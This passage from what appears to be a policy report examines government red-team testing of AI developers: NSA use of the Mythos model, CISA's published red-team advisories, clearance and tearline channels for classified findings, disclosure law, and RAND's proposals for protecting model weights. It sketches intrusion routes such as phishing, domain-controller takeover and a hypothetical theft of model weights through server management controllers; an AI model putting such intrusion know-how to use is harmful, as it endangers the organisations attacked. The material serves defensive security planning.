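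Anthropic was meanwhile in a legal fight with the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs. In February the Pentagon had threatened to cut the company off unless it dropped its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a "supply chain risk". A federal judge in California blocked one version of the label in March, but an appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon's blacklist stand in April. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* reports that the ban exempted the NSA, but Axios presented the agency's use of Mythos as contradicting the department's case.

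The NSA has a good reason to help protect Mythos, because a Chinese intelligence service that stole it would have the same hacking tool. The agency's interests are therefore closer to the developer's than they would be to an ordinary software company's. But the NSA may hesitate to report a problem if doing so would interrupt its access to the model. A developer in a quarrel with the Pentagon also would not want the NSA, a Pentagon agency, to hold a list of its weaknesses.

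Mythos could also overwhelm the VEP. Any flaw that the NSA finds with the model should go through the same review as other government discoveries. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June 2026. If the NSA found even a tenth as many, a board that meets monthly could not discuss each one properly. The agencies would have to disclose most of them without debate or find grounds to skip the review. However, software makers now use Mythos on their own code, so a flaw that the NSA keeps may not stay useful for long.

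### Whether attackers make better defenders

The agencies reply that they can protect American networks only because they break into foreign ones. Schneier's *NSA Using Cyberattack for Defense* discusses a case in which the NSA broke into computers that Chinese hackers were using, obtained their source code and new tools, and learned which flaws they exploited. American defenders used the information to block the hackers. In 2017 Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator and a former head of the NSA's hacking unit, argued that the government needs some flaws to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017). According to Punto Informatico's *NSA usa Claude Mythos per attacchi informatici*, a person close to Anthropic defended the NSA's use of Mythos by saying that the best way to build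 a good defence is to build a good attack.

The Chinese case is good evidence that spying can help defenders, and a team that had read a hostile service's source code would run a far more realistic test. The case also supports keeping some flaws secret, since the NSA needed a way into those computers. But it does not justify keeping secret a flaw that the agency found inside the developer's own network, because the company let the testers in so that it could fix what they found. An agency could disclose every such flaw to the developer and still keep those it finds elsewhere.

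### Safeguards a developer could ask for

The most obvious safeguard is a clause that requires the testers to report every flaw to the developer within a few days and lets the developer tell the maker of the affected software. Once the maker knows, the flaw no longer qualifies for the VEP, so the agency no longer has to decide whether to disclose it. An agency might refuse to sign or insist on a national security exception, and the developer would learn something from either response. However, the developer cannot enforce the clause when it does not know that the testers have left a flaw unreported.

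The company can reduce that problem by keeping its own evidence. If it records all traffic during the test and preserves copies of the affected machines, its engineers can reconstruct how the team got in, even if the report leaves out a step. These records would not reveal a flaw that a tester noticed but neither used nor reported.

Separating testers from an agency's hackers would provide only limited protection. The developer could ask for testers from the defensive side of the NSA, or from CISA, and forbid them to talk to the agency's hackers. But if the testers found a flaw in someone else's software, the VEP would require them to submit it, and the secretariat would notify the contacts for every permanent member, including the CIA and the Defense Department, within one business day. A rule meant to protect the public would thus share knowledge of the flaw beyond the testing team. The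 separation would still protect information that the VEP doesn't cover, such as the network's layout and the location of customer records.

Britain has stronger outside checks. GCHQ published its equities process in 2018. The head of its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre, chairs the senior committee, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge from outside the agency, oversees the process. The centre is part of GCHQ, so its head is not neutral, but the commissioner's staff can examine secret decisions.

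An American test could borrow the idea by letting an inspector with a security clearance read both the team's raw notes and the report the developer received. The inspector would not have to describe what the agency had held back. If the developer heard from the inspector only that the report left out two findings, it would know it had not passed.

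## Government security tests of private firms at their own request, 2012 to 2026

An American organisation can ask CISA to attack its network. The agency's red team will spend about three months trying to break in, then help the staff improve their defences, all for free. The Department of Homeland Security began offering free security assessments in about 2012, and CISA took over the work after Congress created the agency in 2018. The published cases show that government testers, with the owner's consent, can take control of large networks using fairly ordinary methods. These cases reveal much less about how well a company would withstand an attack by a leading state. The NSA also offers free services, but only to defence contractors, and these are far less aggressive than a red-team attack.

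### How an organisation applies

An organisation can apply for CISA testing in a few minutes using the *Assessments Service Request Form*. It gives a contact, chooses the critical infrastructure sector it most resembles and ticks the kinds of system it wants tested, such as office networks, industrial controls or cloud services. It also gives its number of staff and customers and states whether it has a security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks and responds to them. Private organisations outside critical infrastructure can apply too. AI is not an official sector, but an AI developer could choose information technology.

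*Risk and Vulnerability Assessment*, a set of fact sheets that circulated in 2020, describes the later steps. It came from NCATS, the Department of Homeland Security group that ran the tests. The red team explains what it can do, the organisation signs the documents, and the two sides agree on a schedule and scope. The organisation also appoints trusted agents, employees who deal with the testers while the defenders remain unaware of the test.

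The attack takes 90 days. The team tries to get in quietly, spread through the network and stay there. Once it is well established, it deliberately makes its activity easier to detect to see whether anyone responds. An organisation may miss the quiet phase simply because the team is skilled, but if it also misses the obvious activity, there is a problem with its monitoring. Afterwards the team briefs the organisation on site, trains its technical staff and delivers a written report.

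NCATS also offered quicker tests. A "risk and vulnerability assessment" took ten days, half from outside the network and half from inside, and the testers followed up on repairs over 180 days. A remote penetration test could last six weeks but covered only systems reachable from the internet. An AI developer would learn little from either test about whether a patient intruder could get from a secretary's laptop to the model weights.

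The testers promised not to share findings that identified an organisation without its written consent, though they used anonymised data to study trends. CISA adds in a fact sheet on industrial systems that an applicant's information may qualify as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, which is exempt from public records requests. A developer might therefore get by statute some of the secrecy that the NSA won in court when EPIC asked about the agency's dealings with Google, but it would first have to show that its systems count as critical infrastructure.

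CISA occasionally publishes advisories describing its tests. It writes each one with the help of the tested organisation, which it does not name. It has issued four, covering five organisations.

### Organisations that asked for a test

The first advisory, from February 2023, concerned a large operator of critical infrastructure with sites across the United States. CISA's team aimed in the 2022 test to reach certain "sensitive business systems", the ones the operator most needed to protect (CISA, 2023). The team used phishing emails to get into workstations at separate sites and eventually took over a domain controller, the server that decides who may log in to what. Control of that server lets an intruder impersonate almost anyone in the organisation.

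The team reached machines next to the sensitive systems but not the systems themselves. Requests for a second proof of identity kept it out of one. It had a workable plan for getting into another but ran out of time, as CISA acknowledged, so the deadline may have protected that system more than any defence did. A foreign intelligence service would have kept going. CISA credited the operator with a "mature cyber posture", yet the operator noticed nothing, even when the team tried to provoke a response. A similar description should therefore not reassure an AI developer much.

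In November 2024, *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (CISA 2024) described a second test that an organisation had requested. CISA's team began with no inside knowledge and sent tailored emails to 13 people. One recipient opened two malicious files, but a security control the team had not known about blocked the attack.

The team then searched the organisation's internet-facing machines and found a web shell that someone else had installed. A web shell is a small program that lets an outsider give commands to a server through an ordinary web connection. In its summary, CISA attributes the shell to a third party's earlier security assessment, but in the body of the advisory it reports only that the trusted agents believed the shell was "likely" left over from the organisation's vulnerability disclosure programme, which lets outside researchers report flaws. The defenders hadn't known about the shell,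 so they may have had no good way to find out who else had used it.

If the trusted agents were right, one tester left a way in and the next tester used it. Companies that distrust the NSA worry that it will leave a back door on purpose, but a tester who forgets to remove one can do the same damage. An agreement should require the testers to list every machine they touched and every program they installed.

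CISA's team reported the web shell and a related flaw immediately, which was responsible but affected the rest of the test. The organisation's security staff had already reported the flaw, but its leaders had made fixing it a low priority. After CISA's official warning, the defenders searched for intruders and found much of the team's activity. They took the website offline but left the server running, and took another week to declare an incident. Over several weeks, they reduced the team's foothold to four machines. The warning prompted this search, so nobody can tell how long the defenders would have taken to start one on their own.

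Eventually the red team and the trusted agents agreed that the defenders should watch and report but stop removing the team from the network. The decision resembles the restarts that Herb Lin described in military exercises. It let the team explore more of the network, so its later successes show what an unopposed intruder could do. On another occasion the defenders discovered the team on an important management server, and the trusted agents told them it was a test. CISA noted that a real break-in would have forced the organisation to shut the server down, with serious effects on its business. An AI developer would also want to be told if a test threatened to interrupt an expensive training run, but it would then not learn whether its managers were willing to stop the run.

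The team took over the Windows network about two weeks after getting in and reached several sensitive systems, but it found no path to the isolated network that held the industrial equipment. The team could still interfere with data coming from the equipment. An AI developer might have a similar weakness if it isolated its training cluster well but let an intruder alter the training data on its way to the cluster.

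The team had also infected administrators' computers in the hope that someone would connect one to an isolated network. The team received no signal from any of them on such a network, and after several weeks it lost contact with them. Either nobody had connected the computers to an isolated network, or the isolated networks had blocked their signals. The test could not establish which, although the difference matters greatly to a company that keeps its most valuable files on an isolated network.

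On 25 August 2026 CISA published its fourth advisory, on two tests it had run at the same time. According to WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), one target was a water and wastewater utility and the other belonged to the "government services and facilities" sector. The team used nearly identical methods on both, so this is the closest thing in the public record to a controlled comparison, though of only two organisations.

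At the government organisation, the team took over several workstations and then the wider network without anyone stopping it. It read the security staff's email and watched them receive and ignore alerts about its activity. *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack* (Starks, 2026) reports that thousands of false alarms, some rated more serious, had obscured the real ones. IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* adds that the staff closed one genuine alert as false because they could not work out who owned the affected server.

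At the water utility, three employees clicked on a malicious link, and the security staff cut off their workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The two sides then switched to an assumed-breach test, in which the utility's trusted agents gave the team the access it would have had if nobody had noticed the first attack. The team reached sensitive business systems, cloud services and a gateway computer near the industrial network, where the defenders caught it again.

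The word "passes" in Starks's headline is fair for detection but too generous overall. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, points out that both organisations lost full control of their domains, and WaterISAC agrees. Once the team had one undisturbed machine, the utility could not contain the intrusion. A state willing to send emails for a year would probably get such a machine eventually, perhaps at night or through an employee whose computer the security staff cannot see.

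Crystal Morin, a strategist at the security company Sysdig, told IT Pro that the difference in detection "had nothing to do with tools or maturity". She thought the utility did better because it knew what normal activity looked like on its network. Her explanation is plausible, but two cases are too few to prove it. If she is right, intruders may be harder to detect at an AI developer than at a utility, because AI researchers constantly start new experiments and move large files for legitimate reasons.

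These cases are an imperfect precedent for testing private firms. Private companies may apply, but CISA does not name the organisations it tests, and most large American water utilities are public bodies. The 2022 and 2024 targets may well have been companies, but the public record does not show whether they were.

CISA also chooses which tests to publish, so the five organisations may be unusual. However, CISA wrote in its 2024 advisory that most of its red teams gain access to the system that manages Windows accounts and rarely meet defenders who can secure and monitor it quickly. This suggests that the published failures are fairly typical of the organisations CISA tests.

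### A federal agency tested without notice

A separate law lets CISA look for weaknesses in federal civilian agencies' systems "with or without advance notice to or authorization from agencies". In 2023 it used this power to attack a large agency under a programme called SILENTSHIELD, and it published the results in July 2024 (CISA, 2024).

The test lasted about eight months. For the first five, the team imitated state hackers and then, to attract attention, a wider range of attackers, some of them much less careful. Nobody at the agency noticed in that time, as IT Pro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* also reported. According to CISA's full advisory, the team got into one part of the network through a server that the agency had failed to update for three months. It could not reach the main Windows network from there until an employee fell for a phishing email.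 It then found a file of passwords that a former employee had left behind, including two that nobody had changed in over eight years.

The team had promptly told the agency's trusted agents about the outdated server, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the update and never properly investigated the affected machines. CISA learned that an unknown third party had exploited the same flaw, though its account does not make clear whether this happened at the agency or elsewhere. In both this test and the 2024 one, the team reported a dangerous flaw while still using the access it had gained, so a team can report a flaw promptly without ending the test.

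During the test, a fault in one of the team's hidden programs accidentally sent 8 gigabytes of data across the network in an afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it as unusual. At that rate, a thief could copy the weights of a one-terabyte model in 125 afternoons, within the five months that the team went unnoticed. The comparison is rough, because CISA does not specify how much of the traffic left the agency, and a developer should watch its weights more closely than an agency watches an office computer. But the tools missed eight times RAND's proposed monthly limit of one gigabyte, and such a limit works only if somebody enforces it.

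The team also followed the agency's trusted connections into the networks of two partner agencies and moved onto a machine at one. CISA observed that ordinary assessments rarely test such routes because of legal agreements and questions about who owns the network. CISA could follow them here because its authority covers federal civilian agencies generally, but it has no such authority over a private developer's cloud host.

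In the last three months of the test, the testers met the agency's staff regularly and helped them recognise suspicious behaviour as well as known malicious files. The testers had left the system logs intact so that the staff could reconstruct the break-in. The agency understood how far the testers had gone only after it combined logs from individual machines, internal traffic, outgoing traffic and logins. A developer that plans to use its own records to check its testers' honesty would need to start collecting all of these logs before the test begins.

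### How many tests CISA can carry out

CISA does not routinely publish how many red-team tests it carries out each year or how long applicants wait. Its *Fact Sheet Cyber Service Offerings Overview* states that availability is limited and lists delivery times as available only on request. In fiscal year 2023, CISA and the Coast Guard completed 143 risk and vulnerability assessments. A red-team test occupies its testers for about nine times as long as one of these assessments, so CISA presumably carries out far fewer.

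Cuts in early 2025 probably reduced that number further. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Administration Shakes Up CISA with Staff and Funding Cuts* quotes Christopher Chenoweth, a contract penetration tester for CISA, who wrote that the Department of Government Efficiency, the White House's cost-cutting group, had cut his entire red team and its support staff, more than 100 people, and then a second red team. The magazine reported that about 300 people across the agency lost contracts.

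On 12 March CISA responded in a statement that it had not "laid off" its red team and that the team's work was continuing "without interruption". It also confirmed that it had ended contracts to save money and remove duplication. Both accounts can be accurate, since CISA was talking about its own employees and Chenoweth about contractors. The programme could continue without the two contracted teams, but it is unlikely to carry out as many tests. The advisory of August 2026 does little to settle the question, because CISA could have published it long after the tests took place.

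More cuts followed during the government shutdown that autumn. *CISA Hit By More Layoffs Amid Government Shutdown* (Harris, 2025) reported that the Department of Homeland Security had dismissed 176 employees, many of whom may have worked for CISA. The figure does not show whether any were testers.

The shortage also raises a question of fairness. CISA manages its queue so that no single organisation or sector gets a disproportionate share of the tests. A frontier AI developer can afford a good commercial team, but a small water utility often cannot. If CISA's red team spent three months testing the developer, the utility might have to wait while the developer received a free service, most of which it could have bought.

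### The NSA's services to defence contractors

The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center serves companies that have Pentagon contracts or handle non-public Pentagon information. It gives them a filter that blocks connections to known malicious sites, and it scans their internet-facing systems for weaknesses. In 2024 it added automated penetration testing, which the contractor Horizon3.ai provides, largely for smaller firms in the military's supply chain.

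A company in the testing programme runs Horizon3.ai's software on its own network. The software looks for weak passwords, outdated machines and insecure settings, and tries to combine them into a route an intruder could take. The company can then close the route and run the software again to check the repair. The company can repeat the test every week, whereas CISA's red team might come once in several years.

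The arrangement avoids much of the distrust that followed the Snowden disclosures, because NSA hackers do not enter the network. The company still has to trust the contractor and decide what results the NSA may see. The company also loses the main benefit of NSA testers, which is their experience breaking into well-defended foreign networks. Software cannot test whether an attacker could recruit a disgruntled engineer or deceive a receptionist, and it mostly finds weaknesses its makers already know about. Horizon3.ai sells the product commercially, so an AI developer could use it without involving the government.

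Several developers would have been eligible for the NSA's help through their Pentagon contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. But Anthropic's dispute with the department in 2026 showed a weakness in tying protection to contracts. A developer that loses its Pentagon business may also lose access to the services, even though foreign thieves would still want its models just as much.

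### What an AI developer could take from these services

No frontier AI developer has publicly confirmed a CISA red-team test, and the public record shows none using the NSA's automated testing. One may have done so privately, since neither agency routinely names its clients. In June 2024 CISA held an AI security exercise with companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, but the participants only talked through a hypothetical incident, as the planners of Eligible Receiver did with the power grid.

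Much of CISA's procedure would suit a developer without major changes. The trusted agents in the 2024 test gave the team a list of targets and added to it during the test. A developer's agents could do the same with the servers that hold its weights and training data. The fallback to an assumed-breach test would also be useful, because without it a three-month test of a company with good email security would assess only that email security.

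The strength of the attack carries over less well. NCATS described its red team as imitating state hackers with "publicly available tools and data". CISA's testers went somewhat further in the SILENTSHIELD test, where they wrote some of their own software and exploited the outdated server about two weeks before attack code for it appeared in a popular public toolkit. Even so, the attacks CISA has described relied on deceptive emails, poor passwords, bad settings and flaws that the makers already knew about. A small team using those methods for three months is closer to RAND's OC3 than to OC4, a state's standard operation.

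A developer that has never had a serious test could learn a great deal from such a team, as all five organisations did. But commercial firms can attack at about the same level, so the case for using CISA depends on what it could add to their work. It might borrow NSA specialists under the legal arrangement for lending staff, or use intelligence about how a particular foreign service is attacking AI companies. CISA has not publicly described a test of a private firm that included either.

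The organisation in the 2024 test had left a known flaw in place because its leaders underestimated the risk. An AI developer's managers could easily do the same if fixing a flaw would delay a new model, so the developer should have the testers brief its board directly.

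## Passing classified findings to company staff without clearances

CISA's testers mostly used public methods, so they could give a tested organisation's technical staff a written report and train them to act on it. An NSA team that used secret tools or intelligence would produce some findings that most of a developer's engineers could not legally read. The American government has several channels for passing such information to companies, but their record suggests that agencies can warn a few cleared people and struggle to give the details to whoever has to make the repair. A developer should therefore agree with the agency before the test on how much it will include in an unclassified version of each finding.

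### Why a company's own weakness can be secret

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the rules for classified information. An official may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it, and if its release could be expected to damage national security. The information must also fall into one of the order's categories, which include intelligence sources and methods. A government red team's report can meet these conditions even though it describes a private network.

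If the team got in with a zero-day that the NSA also uses abroad, a precise description would help foreign defenders recognise the tool. If the team chose its route because an intercepted message showed that a foreign service planned to use it, the report could expose the intercept. The report could also reveal a weakness in a government agency that runs the same equipment as the developer.

The order requires officials to mark each portion of a classified document, which makes it easier to release paragraphs without such secrets, like those about weak passwords. It also forbids classifying information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment.

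The agency has less control over what the developer sees for itself. The order normally doesn't cover the company's own recordings of the test, because the government neither made nor owns them. The agency might ask for a clause giving it control of any recording that captures its tools. The developer should be reluctant to agree, since those recordings are its main check on whether the testers reported everything.

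### Clearances for people and companies

A clearance alone does not entitle anyone to read a secret report. An agency must judge the person eligible, and the person must sign a nondisclosure agreement and need the information, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues write in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that the background investigation for a clearance covers finances, foreign contacts, drug use and more.

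Companies have long complained about poor access to government threat information. *Government, industry fall short in sharing cyber threat data* (Route Fifty, 2010) describes a GAO survey in which only 27 per cent of 56 industry representatives said the government gave them timely and usable threat information to a great or moderate extent. They also lacked clearances and a secure way to receive secret material. In 2023, after 13 years of new programmes, 13 of the 21 federal agencies and outside bodies that GAO interviewed still named limited sharing of classified or sensitive information as a problem. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show whether sharing improved.

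The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) gives the most recent figures on clearances for private-sector partners. The Department of Homeland Security authorised 256 in 2023 and 396 in 2024. The FBI authorised 12 in 2023 and 19 in 2024, though seven of the 19 people were still under investigation. The inspectors general concluded that agencies had authorised clearances "as needed".

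However, few agencies shared classified threat indicators with those new clearance holders. Homeland Security stopped sharing them in 2024, the same year it authorised more clearances. The Defense Department (including the NSA), Energy, Treasury, Commerce and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence shared none with private companies in either year. That left only parts of the Justice Department sharing them. These figures cover only technical signs of attack and defensive measures, so the NSA may have briefed contractors on other matters. They still suggest that an AI developer could spend months getting its staff cleared and then receive very little.

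An employee with a personal clearance usually has to read the report in a government office. A company that wants to keep classified documents on its own premises needs a facility clearance, which requires approved storage and a trained security officer. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company for work that involves secrets, and officials check whether foreign owners could influence it. A developer with large foreign investors might have to restructure its board or isolate part of the business. A developer that fell out with the Pentagon, as Anthropic did in 2026, could also lose its sponsor.

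Short-term access is faster to arrange than a full clearance. In 2013 the FBI gave temporary clearances to scores of bank executives and briefed them by secure video on the attackers who were disrupting the banks' websites. It still grants such access in some operations after an abbreviated background check. This would suit a board member who needs to hear about one urgent finding, but the board member could not then explain it to an uncleared colleague.

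### Sharing without a clearance

The usual alternative is a tearline, a passage in which the agency restates the substance of a secret report without revealing its sources. Readers could once tear the page at the line. In February 2013 President Obama ordered agencies to produce unclassified reports on cyber threats to specific American targets, which in practice often means writing tearlines. Treasury staff similarly rewrite intelligence for banks at an unclassified level, and the department's intelligence office verifies the result before it goes out.

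Rewriting classified findings for uncleared staff takes time and sometimes removes the most useful fact. Transportation Security Administration (TSA) officials told GAO that classified reports hid the names of American companies that hackers had targeted, and that they had difficulty getting the names released so that TSA could warn the companies. A red team would not have this problem because it knows whose network it attacked, but delay would be harder to avoid. The FBI, for example, sent out a notice in March 2022 about attacks on election officials the previous October. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) records that CISA and others planned to make it easier to extract the unclassified parts of threat indicators from classified systems.

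Enhanced Cybersecurity Services was a programme for protecting companies without showing them classified information. The government gave classified signs of attack, such as the internet addresses of hostile servers, to cleared commercial providers, which checked their customers' traffic for matches. Only about 15 organisations were taking part in October 2022. The programme closed in December 2023, after CISA decided that the presumed successes of using classified indicators did not justify the technology and staff costs.

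A secret filter might be more worthwhile if it covered a weakness that a red team had found, because it would block an attack that the team had shown to work. But the developer would have to run a device it could not inspect.

### The law on sharing threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share information about threats with the government or one another. It is separate from the agency CISA, which has the same initials. CNAS (2026), a Washington research organisation, explains that the public cannot obtain information shared under the Act through records requests and that regulators cannot use it against the company. The Act also protects companies from some lawsuits and from antitrust claims.

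The Act's definition of a threat indicator includes methods of defeating security controls and exploiting vulnerabilities, so much of a red team's report would probably qualify. A developer could use the Act to warn its competitors about a route into its servers, after removing unrelated personal details. But the Act does not declassify anything. It helps companies share information, whereas the main difficulty after a state-grade test is getting information out of the agency.

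The Act's future is also uncertain. It lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Congress then extended it to 30 September and later to 11 December 2026. The House passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. But MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a vote to begin debating the Senate's version failed by 50 to 46 in July. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, insists that any long renewal include a provision on free speech.

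People disagree about how much a lapse in the Act matters. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of security firms that share threat data, has seen little change without a long-term extension. Industry groups argue that fast sharing depends on legal certainty. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that they also told House leaders that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearing house for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, would be at risk without the Act. Both could be right, since firms that already share every day may continue while a cautious newcomer's lawyers advise it to wait. Information that a company shares while the Act is in force stays protected after the Act expires, so a developer with a lesson to pass on has a reason to share it promptly.

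A developer can get more stable protection for documents it hands over before a test, such as network plans, if it asks in writing for them to be treated as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information and CISA agrees. Congress created this protection in 2002 without an expiry date. It exempts the documents from public records requests and generally prevents officials and litigants from using them in civil lawsuits without the developer's consent. It does not cover the developer's own records of the same facts.

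### One finding in three versions

Suppose an NSA team steals a dummy model through the management controllers in a developer's servers. These controllers are small, separate computers that let administrators restart and repair a server remotely.

In the classified report, the team explains that it sent the controllers an overlong login request, which made them run the team's code because of a flaw the maker didn't know about. The team names the NSA tool it then used to read the weights' decryption key from the server's memory. It chose this route because an intercepted message showed that a foreign service was preparing to use it. The team also lists the internet addresses that service uses. Two government data centres have the same controllers.

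In the tearline, the agency tells the developer's security chief that a capable state could take over the servers through their controllers without leaving a trace in the operating system's logs. It advises her to move the controllers to a separate network within two weeks and let administrators reach them only through a guarded gateway. She can now order roughly the right repair, but she doesn't know that a foreign service is preparing the attack, so she may do less urgent work first. Without the list of addresses, she can't search old records to find out whether the service has already broken in. She also can't ask the maker to correct the flaw.

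The security chief then writes a repair ticket telling an uncleared engineer to block every connection to the controllers except those from the new gateway. The engineer discovers that a monitoring program needs to reach 40 of them directly, and he makes an exception for it. Anyone who had read the classified report would see that this leaves the controllers vulnerable, because an intruder on the monitoring machine could send the overlong request. The exception looks like a sensible compromise to someone who has read only the ticket. The engineer can check that the gateway refuses ordinary connections, but he doesn't know to test an overlong request.

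The agency could compensate for much of this by repeating the attack after the repair, which would show whether the repair works without explaining why. It could also let the security chief add to the ticket that nobody may make exceptions and that the gateway should reject login requests above a certain length. These details would make the ticket much better, but a curious engineer could work out from them almost exactly where to look for the flaw.

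Other repairs give away secrets less directly. If the developer suddenly replaces thousands of controllers with another maker's product, the suppliers will wonder why. The developer could hide the change in a planned rebuild of the whole management network, but the weights would remain exposed until the rebuild was finished. The agency could avoid most of these problems by reporting the flaw to the maker. Once the maker released an update, there would be little reason to keep anything secret except the intercept and perhaps the tool.

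### Keeping the findings safe

The three versions would be stored in at least three places, and a thief would need to break into only the least protected one. That is probably the developer's ticket system, which many employees use. In 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed that an intruder had used a privileged account on its bug tracker to read confidential reports of security flaws. Mozilla believed the intruder had used one of those flaws to attack Firefox users.

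Government stores of sensitive material are vulnerable too, as the theft of the NSA's hacking tools showed. In January 2024 an intruder broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that anyone had copied the data but warned the companies that someone might have seen it. Gekker and colleagues reasonably recommend treating any shared store of AI security incident records as a valuable target for attackers.

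Classification protects a report against casual leaks and keeps it from journalists and competitors. It gives the developer less protection from the foreign intelligence services it fears most, since they specialise in stealing classified documents. It also keeps the report from staff without clearances who could fix the problem and make the report obsolete. Over a year or two, fixing the problem quickly probably reduces the risk more than guarding the report more closely.

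Sharing anonymised lessons would help other developers without revealing whose network the team had entered. Gekker and colleagues suggest combining anonymity with limits on who may see the details. There are so few frontier developers, though, that a description of an unusual training cluster could identify its owner. The best lessons to share are therefore about common products, where any of several companies might have been the target.

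Publication should wait until the repairs work. The same paper suggests possible deadlines of two weeks for urgent flaws and four for high-priority ones, with a second test to confirm each repair. CISA's public advisories show that testers can publish useful accounts without naming the organisation they tested. A longer delay might be wise if an AI developer has to replace hardware, because some servers will remain vulnerable for months.

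Destroying reports reduces what a thief can steal, but it also removes evidence a later team would need to check old repairs. Federal law also controls the destruction of government records, so an agency can't simply shred its copy. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a short account of the weakness and its repair and, where the law allows, delete the step-by-step instructions and any captured passwords once the second test succeeds. Until then, the ticket system should list only the work to be done, with the explanation stored separately.

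### Foreign employees

The US government normally grants security clearances only to citizens. It can give foreigners limited access to specific classified information, but rarely does. Frontier developers employ many researchers from abroad, and one of them may understand the training cluster better than any cleared colleague. If the company excludes that person, its fix may be worse.

Even an unclassified tearline may not reach all of a company's staff. A representative of one industry council told GAO that American companies with an international presence could not always get restricted information, even when it was merely marked "For Official Use Only". A developer with engineers in London and Zurich should ask the agency to state in writing which employees may read each version. The June 2026 order on foreign nationals' use of Anthropic models showed that officials' concern about foreigners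 extends beyond secret documents.

Concern about insiders has some basis. Gekker and colleagues cite a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit, and North Koreans who used stolen identities to get remote technology jobs in the United States. They suggest that the government could run selected checks on staff in sensitive jobs, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a formal clearance. A company could then judge a foreign engineer on more than his nationality. If it assigned work purely by national origin, it could face a discrimination claim. But passing the checks would not permit the engineer to read classified material.

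### Telling investors and regulators

A successful test does not by itself trigger most duties to report a cyberattack. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but the rule covers only unauthorised incidents, and the developer authorised the test. The 2022 law on reporting attacks against critical infrastructure similarly excludes good-faith tests that the owner requested. CISA's rule to carry out that law missed its October 2025 deadline and had been under White House review since 1 October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times.

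If the testers find a real intruder, the company may have to report it. The 2022 law will give covered companies 72 hours to report from the time they reasonably believe a serious incident has occurred. If the evidence is a secret intercept that only the security chief has seen, her colleagues would not know whether the 72 hours had begun. The Attorney General can delay disclosure to investors if it would seriously threaten national security or public safety. Federal rules also bar companies from including classified information in public filings, but companies must still disclose what they can.

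A finding can also make an existing public statement misleading. In 2024 a federal judge allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission to pursue a fraud claim against SolarWinds over a description of its security that internal assessments allegedly contradicted. The commission dropped the case in November 2025, but the judge's reasoning would apply to a developer that told investors it could stop OC4 attackers while holding a report that showed otherwise. The ban on securities fraud also covers private companies when they raise money. California separately bars large frontier developers from misleading the public about how they follow their own safety frameworks, which must cover the security of unreleased weights.

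The lawyer who approves the company's public statements may not be allowed to read a classified finding that shows one of them is false, and the security chief may not be allowed to tell him about it. The developer should have at least one lawyer cleared before the test. It should also ask the agency for an unclassified sentence on the overall result, so that the lawyer can correct a false claim without describing the flaw.

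## Proposals for state-grade tests of AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have proposed several ways to test AI developers against attackers as capable as a leading state. The earliest proposal, a RAND study, recommended that companies hire better red teams. In 2025 its first author asked the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA to carry out the attacks. The most detailed design, from June 2026, would start with one or two volunteers and might become compulsory for some developers in its third year. Most of the proposals describe the attack more carefully than what happens afterward, including who may read the findings and who tells a software maker about a newly discovered flaw.

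### RAND's outside red teams

RAND published an interim report of its study of model weights in 2023 and the final report in 2024. The final report drew on interviews with 32 experts, including six government national security staff. RAND calls for outside testing from SL2 upwards. At SL2, an accredited firm reviews the system and tries to break in. At SL3, the company hires an elite team, gives it enough money for complicated attacks, and hands over the system's design, its code and an employee's login details. The team can also request any further access it needs to test other parts of the system. At SL4, testers repeatedly try to extract the weights, both by hand and with automated tools. SL5 mainly adds a search for zero-days.

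RAND also proposes that if a company claims to have several independent layers of defence, testers should attack each one separately and count a breach of any layer as a failure of the whole system. If an SL5 system has eight layers, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of surviving its test, the company passes all eight tests only 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸), although a real attacker who had to defeat every layer would almost never succeed. The rule still makes sense, because an attacker with a stock of zero-days may get through several layers at once, and the remaining layers would then have to stop the attack on their own.

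The study didn't cover government action, so it left open who could supply a team able to imitate an OC5 attacker. Sella Nevo, its first author, gave an answer the following year.

### Two plans from 2025

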